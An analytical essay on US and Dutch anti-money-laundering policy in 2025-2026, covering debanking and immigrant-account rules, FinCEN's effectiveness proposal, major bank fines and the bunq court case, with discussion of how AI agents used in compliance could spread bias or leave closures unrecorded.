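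The newest American figures concern migrants and are harder to interpret. Berry (2026), in *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown*, reported in June that more than 20,000 consumers had abruptly lost accounts in recent months. Experts believe the banks were responding to the Trump administration's immigration policies, but the banks have not confirmed this, and some of the closures probably came before the May order described below.

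Migrants may also be leaving banks by their own choice. *El miedo a las deportaciones está alejando a inmigrantes de los bancos* (2026), a Bloomberg story in La República, links fear of deportation to a fall of more than 70% between 2024 and 2025 in the share of loans going to people with no credit history. This is a rough measure, because many citizens have no credit history either, but the fall happened before any 2026 rule could have caused it.

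### The fair-banking order of August 2025

On 7 August 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14331, published in the Federal Register as *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* (2025). According to the order, after the Capitol riot of January 2021 the federal government suggested that banks flag customers who had dealt with companies like the outdoor retailer Cabela's, or whose payments to friends contained terms like "MAGA". The order says that nothing specific tied these customers to a crime. It also says that regulators pushed banks away from lawful industries the regulators disliked.

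Trump declared that banking decisions must rest on "individualized, objective, and risk-based analyses". Regulators had 120 days to look for banks with policies that encouraged "politicized or unlawful debanking", and could fine those banks where existing law allowed. Regulators also had 180 days to remove reputation risk, the danger that a customer might embarrass the bank, from their manuals.

It is unclear how far the executive order protects customers from group closures. The order defines debanking as restricting someone's services because of political or religious beliefs, or because of lawful business activities that the bank disfavours for political reasons. The law firm Covington's *Executive Order Raises Temperature on Debanking Issues* (2025) points out that this definition leaves banks free to act on genuine credit or money-laundering risk. Unlike Florida's state rule, the definition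 does not require a separate decision for each customer. Kilpatrick Townsend's *Avoiding Prohibited "Debanking" Practices* (2025) calls the word "individualized" the order's main principle, but agrees that banks may restrict services for money-laundering risk if they document and justify the decision.

Under either reading, a bank is in trouble if it closes a money-transfer firm's account for political reasons, but it can close the account for money-laundering risk if it documents that risk well. Since the bank writes the documentation itself, almost any bank can give money-laundering risk as its reason.

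The order's legal force is also uncertain. In *Arnold & Porter Discusses “Debanking” Executive Order* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), lawyers at the firm called its authority "dubious". Covington found that none of the statutes the order cites specifically forbids closing an account on political grounds. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination based on religion or national origin, but it covers loans, not deposit accounts.

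Complaints to the consumer regulator gave little sign that political closures were common. Kerber (2025), in *Just 35 Complaints of Debanking Cite Political Bias Despite Trump Order*, found that under 1% of the customers who filed detailed complaints about closed accounts mentioned political bias. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because customers whose banks give no reason cannot know whether politics played a part. In September 2026, regulators issued a statement that addressed what banks may tell such customers.

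The part of the order about reputation risk has had the most definite result. According to Spencer Fane's *The Debanking Minefield*, two of the main bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), have adopted a rule that bars them from criticising a bank over reputation risk or using it to press for account closures. The rule removes one source of pressure from examiners, but it does not change the calculation for the $5,000 account, which did not involve reputation.

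### Executive Order 14406 and the June advisory

Nine months later the same administration asked banks to look harder at one group. In the White House's *Restoring Integrity to America’s Financial System*, Executive Order 14406 of 19 May 2026, Trump told the Treasury to issue an advisory on people without work authorisation and the employers who hire them. He listed the kinds of red flag it should describe:

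- employers or labour brokers who evade payroll taxes;
- foreign identity documents, nominee accounts and shell companies that hide who owns an account or who is being paid;
- unregistered payment firms and person-to-person apps used for off-the-books wages;
- repeated small cash withdrawals or deposits that follow a pay cycle;
- signs of forced labour;
- an individual taxpayer identification number (ITIN), used to open an account or borrow by someone without verified lawful status.

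The tax authority issues Individual Taxpayer Identification Numbers (ITINs) to people who need a taxpayer number for federal taxes but cannot get a Social Security number. Unlike most items on the list, which describe what a customer does with money, an ITIN is a fact about the customer's paperwork. Under the order, it "may be identified as a risk factor requiring enhanced due diligence".

FinCEN (2026) and three bank regulators published the advisory on 5 June. The government's best evidence is a payroll scheme in which a labour broker sets up a shell company, often with a foreign passport or an ITIN. Building contractors write the company cheques for framing or drywall that it never supplied. The broker cashes the cheques in small amounts, keeps 4% to 10%, and pays the workers in cash, by cheque or through an app, without withholding tax. In one case, two people ran about $89 million in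 cheques through such companies between 2015 and 2022 and cost the government more than $38 million. One of them received 17 years in prison.

FinCEN counts over $2.5 billion in suspicious activity of this type in banks' 2025 reports. The figure is a poor guide to how much of that activity was criminal, because it measures suspicion and banks had been looking for the pattern since FinCEN described it in a 2023 notice. But the scheme is real, and it harms honest employers and the tax authority. The advisory also describes people who work under stolen Social Security numbers, which can leave the victims with higher taxes and lost benefits.

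Banker & Tradesman's *Trump Orders Banks to Take Closer Look at Clients' Citizenship* quotes a simpler argument from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent: "So how do you know your customer" if you don't know whether the person is in the country legally? The order adds the concern that a deported borrower may stop repaying. According to Volkova (2026), in *CFPB, Fincen guidance casts a pall over ITIN lending*, the advisory and a parallel statement from the consumer regulator could discourage banks from giving mortgages to ITIN holders.

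Groups with different politics have criticized the order. Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, said it would turn front-line bank staff into "de facto immigration enforcement agents". The National Consumer Law Center's *Top 10 Reasons Why Recent Trump Administration Efforts to Debank Immigrants* (2026) argues that banks will struggle to determine a person's immigration status, and that people without accounts have to carry cash that thieves can take. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objects to the cost and intrusion for everyone else, since a bank looking for non-citizens has to check citizens too.

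Neither side can say how risky these customers are. *Treasury warns banks of 'red flags' tied to customers*, an Associated Press story published by 560 The Answer, notes that no reliable public figures exist because banks have never collected information on immigration status. The missing data is a serious gap in a policy described as risk-based.

### From a risk factor to a requirement

Nobody has ordered banks to close migrants' accounts. *No, los bancos no cerrarán las cuentas de inmigrantes*, a PolitiFact fact check (Briceño, 2026), corrected videos claiming that banks would do so on 19 July. Banks had lobbied against a stricter version that would have required them to collect every customer's citizenship, and they largely succeeded. In the advisory, FinCEN tells banks that no single red flag is conclusive, that customers of the same type do not all carry the same level of risk, and that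 the red flags create no new obligation.

However, Trump said in early June that accounts used to enable illegal immigration "will be shut down", as the Latin Times reported in *Trump Moves to Restrict Financial Access for Undocumented Migrants* (2026). An Associated Press report in Newsday described the policy as a push to remove undocumented workers from the banking system "without explicitly mandating that banks do so".

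*FinCEN and Banking Agencies Issue Joint Advisory on Non-Work-Authorized Populations* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, shows how a flag that banks may discount becomes one they act on. A bank may still formally decide that an ITIN customer needs no extra checks, but Mayer Brown expects examiners to look for that decision and tells banks to record the factors they weighed and be ready to explain them. The bank therefore has to write a much longer justification for treating the customer normally than for imposing extra checks. If those checks cost $8,000 on a $5,000 account, the bank will probably close it. The firm warns that uneven treatment could bring discrimination claims under the fair-lending laws, but those laws cover credit, so the warning does little for someone who only wants a current account.

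Mayer Brown also predicted that "encouragement" might soon become a requirement, and FinCEN has now proposed one in one area. Trump had asked for changes to the due diligence rules within 90 days. FinCEN published its proposal on 17 November, about three months late. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) explains the three changes. A bank would no longer have to identify a company's owners again each time the company opens another account, which would make permanent a relief FinCEN had already granted. The bank could ask about an owner's immigration status and right to work where other risk factors warrant it. It could no longer accept an ITIN in place of a Social Security number when identifying a company's owners.

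Bessent, quoted in Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026), said the proposal "cuts unnecessary burden" and gives institutions more flexibility. That fairly describes the first change, which WilmerHale also welcomes, but the ITIN change takes flexibility away. The June advisory let a bank weigh an ITIN against everything else it knew about a business, whereas the proposal would bar the bank from accepting one at all, even from an owner it had known for twenty years.

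The proposal covers the owners of companies and would not change the rules for personal accounts, so it is narrower than the headlines suggest. The public can comment until 19 January 2027. WilmerHale advises banks to be cautious even if FinCEN adopts the proposal, because Congress, the states or a later administration may examine why banks asked customers about immigration.

### How an agent could turn a red flag into a group rule

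An agent would have to work with red flags like these two from FinCEN's advisory. The first describes a self-employed customer who opens an account with an ITIN or foreign passport, receives many cheques from several companies, and then repeatedly withdraws the money in small sums. This closely resembles the payroll scheme. The second describes someone who works in farming, construction, domestic service, hospitality or staffing, opens an account with an ITIN, and uses it mainly to send money abroad. That could be a broker's courier or a hotel cleaner who supports her parents.

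Suppose a bank's policy team copies these flags into an agent's instructions and adds Mayer Brown's advice to record a reason whenever an ITIN customer does not get extra checks. When the agent reviews the cleaner's file, it can escalate her just by citing the ITIN flag, but to clear her it has to find out what she earns, check whether the transfers fit, and write that up. The instructions may well include FinCEN's warning against relying on a single flag, but the agent can satisfy it on paper by naming a second one, since her job and her transfers are both on the list. Her ITIN, job and transfers all stem from the same ordinary circumstances, so together they are much weaker evidence of crime than three independent warnings would be.

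The 1% threshold from the money-transfer example makes this worse. Suppose customers in these trades have a 0.6% chance of being involved in a scheme, and the bank assumes an ITIN doubles it. The resulting 1.2% is above the threshold, so closing every such account looks justified by the risk, even though 988 of every 1,000 customers are not involved in a scheme. The doubling is a guess, because there are no public figures on the real risk. An agent might take that guess from the wording of its instructions, from text it read in training, or from the bank's past closures.

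The ITIN is also a poor proxy for the government's own purpose. A worker who uses a stolen Social Security number has no ITIN to show, so a rule about ITINs misses the identity theft that the advisory puts first. Mayer Brown explains that a genuine Social Security number doesn't establish a customer's status either, because the number stays the same after permission to work ends. FinCEN's other suggestion, checking a doubtful number against the Social Security Administration's records, is a better test for stolen identities and is applied to individual customers.

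Deleting nationality from the file would not solve the problem, because a model can infer it from a name, a place of birth, the country that receives the transfers, or the type of document. Trump also asked regulators in Executive Order 14406 to consider the risks of identity cards issued by foreign consulates. Perkins Coie, another law firm, names the Matrícula Consular, which Mexican consulates issue, as the most notable of these. Telling an agent to distrust that card in practice means telling it to distrust the Mexicans who use it.

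Human reviewers have prejudices too, but these vary from one reviewer to another. If three out of twenty reviewers distrust foreign documents and cases are assigned at random, about 15% of customers with such documents will get one of those three. A single agent with the same bias applies it to every such customer. If several banks buy that agent from one supplier, a customer whom one bank refuses is likely to be refused by the next. European law gives people some right to have a human review an automated decision, but a reviewer who sees only the agent's summary may agree with it.

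Language models have shown group bias in mortgage lending, a neighbouring field. In 2024 Donald Bowen and three colleagues took 1,000 real American loan applications, varied only the applicant's stated race and credit score, and asked several leading language models whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. The models recommended refusing Black applicants more often than otherwise identical white ones. With one of the main models, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher than a white applicant to have the same chance of approval. Telling the model to use no bias removed most of that gap.

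These models are older, the decision was about credit, and the application stated the applicant's race, so we can infer little from the size of the effect about how a current agent would rate a money-transfer customer. The test design carries over well, however. A bank can take the cleaner's file, change only her name, and run it again. If the risk rating changes, the agent is reacting to the name. The bank can then replace the ITIN with a Social Security number. Its policy may require some change in the rating in that case, and the bank has to decide how much it can defend. Nobody can run this test on a human reviewer, who would remember the first file. An agent's consistency spreads its bias but also makes that bias easier to find, including in audits that compare closures by group.

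An agent could also help a bank keep these customers. Enhanced due diligence on the cleaner means comparing her transfers with her wages, and an agent can do that cheaply for every ITIN customer the bank has. The red flag would then lead to a few minutes of checking instead of a closed account. As with the $500 review, this depends on the bank using the saving to look at people individually.

### When leaving a whole category is a judgement of risk

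Banks can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that they are private businesses and that some lines of work do carry more risk. A small bank with two compliance officers may be right to decide that it cannot safely serve foreign banks at all. When it handles a payment for a foreign bank, it is dealing with that bank's customers, whom it has never met. If it cannot tell who they are, it cannot do what the law requires, even if the foreign bank's managers are honest. Covington's reading of the fair-banking order allows for such a decision, and the finding that correspondent banks withdrew more from countries with weak controls suggests that some exits are of this kind.

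Unlike a bank that is de-risking, the small bank could say what it lacks, perhaps reliable information about who is behind each payment, and would reconsider if a customer supplied it. It could also explain why a milder measure, such as a cap on the size of transfers, would not be enough. No fact about the customer would have changed the decision to close the $5,000 account. That decision was probably lawful and made commercial sense, but it was based on cost.

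Banks have little reason to record that they closed an account to save money. "Elevated money-laundering risk" is the safer reason to give under the fair-banking order, and an agent will produce a page of support for it on request. If the bank later trains or tunes an agent on those files, the training data will include every honest firm it dropped to save $3,000 as an example of a customer too risky to keep.

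## What US regulators changed in 2025 and 2026

American regulators now accept much of the complaint that banks write for examiners instead of investigators. In October 2025 they told banks they could stop some of the work examiners had seemed to expect. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed judging a firm's whole anti-money-laundering programme by whether it is effective. But over the same months the government imposed some of its largest fines for missed reports.

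### The habits behind the October 2025 answers

On 9 October 2025, FinCEN (2025) and the four federal agencies that supervise banks and credit unions jointly answered four common questions about SARs. John Hurley, the Treasury official in charge of financial intelligence, said in FinCEN's announcement that reports should give police useful information without "overwhelming the system with noise". The agencies said the answers changed no legal requirement and created no new expectation, which means banks had been doing work that the law never required.

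One answer deals with cash deposits just under the $10,000 threshold. It is aimed at banks that automatically report such deposits as suspicious because examiners can easily spot the pattern and nobody criticises the report. FinCEN says a report is required only if the bank also has reason to suspect that the customer is trying to avoid the currency report.

The two restaurants each deposit $9,600 every weekend, but a report is now mandatory only if the reviewer has some evidence of the owner's purpose, such as a remark to a teller or two deposits at different branches on the same day. An investigator would want the same evidence, so following the rule here also serves its intent. An agent can find the branch deposits in the payment records, but it will miss the remark unless the teller wrote it down. Structuring remains illegal at any amount, and FinCEN still expects banks' systems to look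 for it, so reviewers will continue to receive these alerts.

In another answer, FinCEN says that a bank need not carry out a separate review of a customer it has reported to see whether the suspicious activity has continued. The bank can rely on its ordinary monitoring, if that is reasonably designed to catch further activity. In October 2000 FinCEN had suggested, "as a general rule of thumb", that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days, because it recognised that repeated filings on one customer were a burden. Over time this was misunderstood as an expectation that banks would separately review every customer they had reported. Examiners seem to have contributed to the misunderstanding, since some faulted banks for lacking evidence of such monitoring. A bank may still follow the 90-day cycle. If it files its first report on day 30, the 90-day period ends on day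 120 and the follow-up is due by day 150.

That history matters for the red flags about migrants that FinCEN published after Executive Order 14406. They too create no obligation on paper.

Under the last answer, a bank need not document a decision not to file, a practice FinCEN had encouraged but not required in 2006. If a bank does document it, "a short, concise statement" is usually enough, with more for complicated investigations. This addresses the habit of writing a long note to defend a closed case against a future examiner. FinCEN estimated that in 2019 writing that note took longer than evaluating the case, and that the notes on all the cases closed that year would have taken about 1.3 million hours.

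The notes may also have encouraged over-reporting. At $60 an hour, the 25 minutes that FinCEN allowed for a note cost the bank $25, so filing a $100 report costs only $75 more than closing the case with a note. If the bank expects to lose $10,000 for each criminal case it misses, then under the filing rule in the crying-wolf model it reports any case with more than a 0.75% chance of being criminal. Dropping the note raises that threshold to 1%, a modest improvement that disappears when an agent writes the notes, because they then cost almost nothing.

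Banks may be slow to stop documenting their decisions not to file suspicious activity reports. The same agencies that signed the answer allowing them to stop also back the examiners' checklist, which includes procedures for documenting those decisions. A compliance officer who has seen both will probably keep writing notes, at least until the bank passes an examination without them.

### What would count as an effective programme

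FinCEN (2026) proposed the larger reform on 10 April, in a rule covering eleven kinds of financial firm, including banks, casinos, brokers and money services businesses. The proposal replaces a 2024 draft. Firms had criticised that draft's risk-assessment requirement as another "check-the-box" exercise. FinCEN wants anti-money-laundering programmes to serve the goals of the Bank Secrecy Act "rather than mere technical compliance".

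In 2020, FinCEN asked for comments on a three-part definition of an effective programme. The last part was that the programme should provide the government with highly useful information. Under the 2026 definition, which omits that part, a programme is effective if the firm has established it and maintains it.

To establish a programme, the firm must design one with four components:

- policies, procedures and controls that follow from an assessment of the firm's own risks;
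- independent testing;
- a named person in the United States who is responsible for the programme;
- continuing training for staff.

To maintain it, the firm must carry out that design "in all material respects". FinCEN's examples of failure include having too few staff to keep following procedures on time, and using a monitoring system that misses a large volume of transactions or a whole type of transaction.

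Suppose a bank's own testing shows that its many restaurant customers with unexplained cash are high-risk. If the bank still classifies them as low-risk in its policies, it has failed to establish an effective programme. If its policies require reviewers to compare cash with card receipts, but an overloaded team skips the comparison for months, the bank has failed to maintain an effective programme, whereas one reviewer skipping it once would be a minor fault.

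FinCEN had good reasons to avoid a pure test of results. It accepts that no bank can detect every illicit payment, and a bank can't control whether an investigator has time to read its reports. But FinCEN also says that Congress told it to focus on outcomes instead of dictating processes, yet its definition consists of processes. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards on money laundering, treats effectiveness and compliance as separate questions. Its latest evaluation of the United States assessed both how effective the country's measures were and how far they complied with FATF's recommendations (FATF, 2026).

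### The limit on action over minor faults

Under the proposal, once a bank has properly established its programme, regulators could take enforcement or significant supervisory action under the programme rule only for a "significant or systemic" failure to carry it out. FinCEN says "isolated, technical, or immaterial" faults would not justify such action. A missing note on one closed alert is presumably such a fault.

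A bank supervisor acting under authority from FinCEN would also have to give FinCEN 30 days' written notice before a significant supervisory action, and consider its views on whether the bank's programme is effective. FinCEN could not veto the action, but it receives the reports, so it is better placed than a bank examiner to judge whether a particular bank's reports are useful. This is the one point in the design where usefulness could influence a supervisor's decision. FinCEN's views would come late, because the bank would already be facing a significant supervisory action.

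The limit has gaps. It protects banks but not the other ten kinds of firm, such as payment companies registered as money services businesses. It does not cover faults in a programme's design, and regulators may treat a bank's failure to update its programme after its risks change as a design fault. The duty to file SARs also comes from a separate rule.

FinCEN says it does not want "paper programs" that meet the requirements on their face without detecting crime. But it includes examiners' "suggestions, or other informal comments" among the ways a bank might learn that its programme is not working, and a bank that fails to respond reasonably to such warnings risks action. If an examiner remarks that the closure notes look thin, the bank has almost as much reason as before to make them longer. After what happened to the 90-day rule of thumb, FinCEN was unwise to leave informal comments with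 that much weight.

### The passages on AI

In the explanation that accompanies the proposal, FinCEN encourages firms to evaluate whether new technology, including machine learning and generative AI, might help them fight financial crime. The proposed rule neither mentions nor requires any particular technology, because new tools may not suit every firm, especially a small one. Firms that "responsibly experiment" with such tools will face no additional risk of major supervisory or enforcement action "solely" because they use them. FinCEN also shares banks' worry that supervisors' guidance on validating models is poorly suited to this kind of work.

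The promise not to punish a bank solely for using AI offers less protection than it seems to, because a regulator was never likely to do that. If an agent closes cases it should have escalated, the regulator will object to the missed cases, which the promise does not cover. The passage also does not distinguish an agent that drafts a narrative for a human to sign from one that closes an alert nobody will look at again.

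The limit on minor faults may protect a bank less when it uses an agent. If one reviewer in fifty misreads a field in foreign payment messages, about 2% of the alerts on those payments are affected, and the bank can fairly call the problem isolated. If an agent that reviews every alert misreads the same field, the mistake affects all of them and looks systemic, although the underlying fault is just as small. This gives banks a strong reason to test their agents before an examiner does, which is one of the better incentives in the proposal.

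### The Federal Reserve's version and the state of the rules

In April, the OCC, FDIC and NCUA joined FinCEN in proposing matching rules. The Federal Reserve did not, although FinCEN had consulted it. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve issued its own proposal on 7 July, with the same risk assessment requirements and the same focus on significant or systemic failures. The law firm describes this proposal as closing a gap, so it would differ from the April proposals more in timing and in which banks it covers than in substance.

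The gap mattered because each agency also has powers of its own. FinCEN can require the agencies to consult it when they use authority it has delegated to them, but it expects them to accept a similar duty when they act under other laws. Without the July proposal, the Federal Reserve could have had more freedom to act against a bank it supervises than the OCC had to act against a competing bank.

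None of these programme rules appears to be final. Morrison Foerster still called them proposals on 26 October 2026. The October 2025 answers are in force because they only interpret existing law, but examiners otherwise still work under the older programme rules.

### What banks may tell a customer

Banks also have a defensive habit of telling customers nothing, since that is the safest way to keep a SAR secret. On 2 September 2026 FinCEN and the four agencies issued a joint statement that explains how far the duty of secrecy goes but changes no legal requirement. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, a bank may not disclose a report or anything that would reveal one, but it may discuss the facts, transactions and documents on which a report is based. It may also tell a customer that a delay, restriction or closure may relate to suspected fraud, and ask what a payment was for or where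 the money came from.

A bank can therefore ask both restaurant owners why their deposits stop at $9,600. The honest owner may explain that he keeps the rest in the safe to avoid the paperwork, and once the bank knows this purpose, the deposits become reportable. Asking is still an improvement, because an investigator can quickly dismiss a report that quotes his explanation. The dealer will have prepared a better story, but the bank can check it against the number of tables in his restaurant.

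The statement may also help some people whose banks closed their accounts without explanation, but only where the bank suspected fraud. It gives banks no new reason to admit that they dropped a money-transfer firm because reviewing it cost too much.

An agent could message customers such questions at little cost on the day an alert appears. It would have to avoid revealing whether the bank had filed a report, even if a customer pressed it, as some might. The simplest precaution is to keep the agent that talks to customers from accessing the filing record.

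### Fines in the same period

On 3 August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services, the American brokerage of the Swiss bank UBS, $125 million for wilful violations of the Bank Secrecy Act. It was FinCEN's largest penalty against a broker-dealer. The previous record was Canaccord Genuity's $80 million penalty in March, according to Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026).

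UBS had already paid a $14.5 million fine in December 2018. Miller Chevalier's *FinCEN Imposes $125 Million Civil Penalty Against UBSFS* explains that the new $125 million penalty rests largely on the firm's failure to make changes after that first order. The second fine was more than eight times the first, and the law firm Troutman concludes that repeat failures will bring sharply higher penalties. The case fits the spirit of the April proposal, since a firm that promises improvements and does not make them has a programme only on paper. The proposed limit on minor faults would not have helped UBS anyway, because it covers only banks and the firm is a broker.

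Larger fines followed in October, including one of $350 million that the OCC imposed on American Express National Bank on 8 October. According to *OCC Fines American Express National Bank $350 Million Over Anti-Money Laundering Failures* (2026), the bank failed over a decade to properly identify and report about $13 billion in suspected trade-based money laundering. Its risk assessment focused on deposit accounts, a fairly narrow part of its business, and gave too little attention to credit and charge cards, which make up most of it.

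Five days later the Treasury announced $1.2 billion in penalties against Bank of America, the third-largest sum in the department's history. The total includes $750 million for the OCC (ABC News, *US hits Bank of America with $1.2 billion fine*, 2026). Brown (2026), in *Bank of America hit with $1.2 billion penalty over money laundering allegations*, writes that the bank reported more than $5 billion in suspicious activity late or not at all. Officials said the bank had put revenue first and limited its compliance resources, and had at times relied on police and other outsiders to notice suspicious customers. The bank replied that it had spent billions on technology, had thousands of staff fighting financial crime, and was well on the way to fixing the problems.

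Bank of America admitted wilful violations between 2018 and 2025. A footnote in FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) explains that in this area of law, "wilful" includes reckless disregard, and the government need not show that a bank knew it was breaking the law. A bank that lets an agent close alerts for a year without checking the results could therefore be found to have acted wilfully.

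These penalties were for large failures over many years, not untidy files, and the April proposal would still let regulators punish such failures. But all of them were for reporting too little or too late, or for the weak controls behind it, and none was for reporting too much. The amounts also tell a bank little about what a missed case might cost, except that it may be enormous. Bank of America paid about 24 cents for each dollar of suspicious activity it mishandled, while American Express paid less than 3 cents, though the comparison is crude because the penalties cover more than missed reports.

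The remedy may produce more reports as well. *Treasury Hits Bank of America With $1.21 Billion in AML and Sanctions* (2026), a reprint of the Treasury's announcement, describes a "lookback", in which the bank and an outside firm must search old transactions for suspicious ones the bank missed. A firm hired to find missed transactions has little reason to leave out doubtful ones. The bank must also undergo an independent review of whether its monitoring is effective, which is closer to what FinCEN says it wants.

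### The December 2026 evaluation

Appel (2026), in *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals*, reported on 3 December that FATF and two partner organisations had found the United States falling short against money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons proliferation. PYMNTS (2026), in *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps*, located the vulnerabilities in corporate transparency and in the regulation of professionals outside finance, a group that usually includes lawyers and accountants. Banks' reports were not the evaluation's main target. Pycraft (2026), in *FATF US evaluation 2026*, reported that the evaluators rated transparency about who owns companies "Low" and placed the country under enhanced follow-up, a closer form of monitoring.

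The evaluators visited in March 2026, a month before FinCEN published its proposal, so their evaluation does not show whether the proposal is a good idea. It is relevant, though, to how much the state needs from banks. In August FinCEN permanently exempted American companies from reporting their owners to the government under the Corporate Transparency Act, according to Morrison Foerster. Investigators trying to find out who is behind a shell company therefore depend more on what a bank learned when the company opened its account. American politicians could respond to the poor rating by putting more pressure on banks, which they already supervise closely, even though the gaps are mostly outside the banks.

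### Does judging effectiveness change what banks write?

The changes probably help in a single case. A reviewer who closes an alert on a busy restaurant no longer has to spend more time writing up the evaluation than doing it, and under the proposal, regulators could not take major action against an otherwise sound bank over one poor note. The reviewer could use some of the time saved to look into the restaurant.

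The current programme rule for banks does not explicitly require them to assess risk. The proposed rule would require them to "identify, assess, and document" their risks, and to update the assessment promptly after any significant change. Examiners would then check whether the bank spends its effort in line with that assessment. Many banks already make such assessments, but the document would carry far more legal weight under the proposed rule. A careful compliance officer would move some of the defensive writing from the note on a single restaurant to the risk assessment, which explains how much attention restaurants get.

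That is still an improvement. An examiner can test the claim that restaurants are low-risk by reviewing a sample of them, but can do little to check the sentence "cash deposits are consistent with a restaurant business". An error in the assessment also affects thousands of customers, so checking the assessment is a better use of an examiner's time.

The weakness is that examiners would mainly check a bank's documents and spending against each other. One agent can write a fluent risk assessment in an afternoon, and another can produce a staffing plan that matches it line by line, even if both ignore the bank's largest risk. The American Express case shows that examiners can catch a risk assessment that focuses on the wrong risks, but that it may take them ten years. To catch it sooner, someone would have to tell the bank which of its reports proved useful and which crimes it missed, and neither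 the answers nor the definition of an effective programme provides for that.

### Closures that leave no record

The answer about documentation makes good sense for human reviewers, who write slowly and can be questioned later. If a reviewer closed the dealer's alert without a note, a manager can ask her why and may learn that she had visited the restaurant, or that she was behind on her quota. Her account is evidence even though her memory will be imperfect.

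If the bank asks an agent the same question a month later, the model runs again, and its answer may differ from what led to the closure, particularly if the bank has changed the agent's instructions or the supplier has updated the model. To check the decision, the bank needs to know which records the agent retrieved, what its instructions were that day, and which version of the model it used. Software can save all of this automatically. FinCEN wanted to spare people from writing a note meant to persuade, but its answer doesn't distinguish that note from these records, so a bank may drop both.

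In a hypothetical case, an agent closes 90,000 alerts in a year, and in December the bank discovers that a badly worded instruction made the agent ignore cash deposits for six weeks in spring. If the bank logged when the instruction changed and which alerts it affected, staff can review just the roughly 10,400 closures from those weeks, which takes about 3,500 hours at FinCEN's 20 minutes per case. Without that log, they have to review the whole year's closures, which takes 30,000 hours.

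A bank also has a reason to prefer not to know whether its agent works. The legal test is whether the bank had "reason to suspect", and a log may show that the agent found card receipts far too small for the cash deposits and closed the alert anyway. A prosecutor would show that log to a jury. A one-line note that the deposits fit the business would leave out the discrepancy and still follow FinCEN's advice to be short and concise. A bank's lawyers could recommend the note over the log without breaking any rule described here, and anyone checking whether the agent works would then have almost nothing to examine.

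## A Dutch bank's court case and the European rule on automated decisions

A supervisor can come to require the methods it is used to, even where the law leaves the method open. In October 2022 the Dutch Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the country's highest court for economic regulation, decided such a dispute, in which the online bank bunq had challenged De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank and banking supervisor.

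### The question bunq did not ask

Dutch money-laundering law sets the results that a bank's know-your-customer checks and monitoring must achieve, such as knowing what an account is for. Where necessary, the bank must also find out where the customer's money comes from.

Banks customarily ask customers what an account is for, and DNB wanted bunq to ask every new customer explicitly, according to the Dutch IT magazine Computable. The law firm Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence* explains that bunq instead gave each new customer a "regular user profile", based on customer data analysis and AI. The expected characteristics included an age between 18 and 60, up to 150 payments a month and a balance of at most €10,000. The vast majority of customers fitted the profile, and bunq could see who did not because all payments ran through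 the app.

DNB objected that giving every customer the same profile does not establish what a particular customer wants the account for. In July 2019 it formally instructed bunq to change its approach. bunq replied that DNB preferred "a system resting squarely on the honesty of fraudsters", as quoted in FinTech Futures' *Digital challenger Bunq wins “landmark” case against Dutch Central Bank*.

Both had a point. Suppose a 19-year-old receives €900 twice a week for a criminal gang and passes it on the same day. He makes or receives about 17 payments a month and his balance stays low, so he is well inside the profile. If he had told the bank that the account was for wages from a Saturday job, the €7,800 arriving each month would look odd, so even a lie at sign-up can be useful to the bank. But software that looks for money leaving on the day it arrives would find him without the bank having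 to ask him anything. Determining which method better serves the law's aim would require comparing how many launderers each one catches. The tribunal had to decide only whether the law required bunq to ask.

### What each side won

The tribunal held that the law prescribes no method for establishing an account's purpose, and that bunq could infer the purpose from the profile. It also rejected some, but not all, of DNB's other complaints. The table follows the summary in DNB's *Beslissing op bezwaar* (2025), a later decision on an objection by bunq.

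| Point in dispute | Who won |
|---|---|
| Establishing the purpose of the account | bunq |
| Monitoring transactions | bunq |
| Analysing the bank's own integrity risks | bunq |
| DNB's demand for outside validation and a statement from management | bunq |
| Investigating the source of customers' money | DNB |
| Identifying the owners of corporate customers | DNB |
| Approving politicians and other prominent officials as customers | DNB |

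bunq (2022) announced a landmark victory over an "antiquated and ineffective" strategy. DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022), published the same day, began with the breaches it had proved. bunq did win the point of principle. However, as Silicon Canals reported, the tribunal found that DNB had not proved bunq's screening method unlawful, which is a weaker finding than that the method works.

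The case matters beyond the Netherlands because the supervisor, DNB, had treated one familiar procedure as the duty itself. A bank could have satisfied DNB by adding a box to its sign-up form, even though a launderer could have entered a false answer such as "groceries".

### The fine of 2025

On 6 May 2025 DNB fined bunq €2.6 million for poor monitoring of high-risk customers between January 2021 and May 2022. The failings predate the tribunal's ruling, but DNB wrote the decision after it, and its approach had visibly changed. DNB assessed whether each customer's file as a whole contained evidence of adequate monitoring. It did not comment on the design of bunq's monitoring, a mix of fixed rules and machine learning, because that choice was primarily bunq's.

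DNB reviewed 36 files, found 24 inadequate and based the fine on four of them. A model that picks out statistically unusual files had helped it select those of private customers. bunq, which had earlier gone to court to defend its own algorithms, objected that DNB's model was a "black box" and risked bias. DNB answered that its staff made the final selection and that the law protects against misuse of every account, typical or not.

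Some of the findings concern missed cases of the kind the law exists to prevent. One young customer's striking pattern of payments never triggered an alert. For two other customers, the system flagged some payments but did not flag others that were sometimes much larger. DNB's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025) adds that bunq could not show why it had reported some transactions and not similar ones.

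bunq replied that no system is watertight, and that it could reduce missed cases only by accepting more false alarms. DNB accepted that a system will miss things. But it argued that a reviewer who considers the whole customer when an alert comes in can catch payments the system overlooked. This is a good argument, and it applies to AI agents too. An agent that sees only the flagged payment cannot make up for a weak alert system, while one that reads the whole account might.

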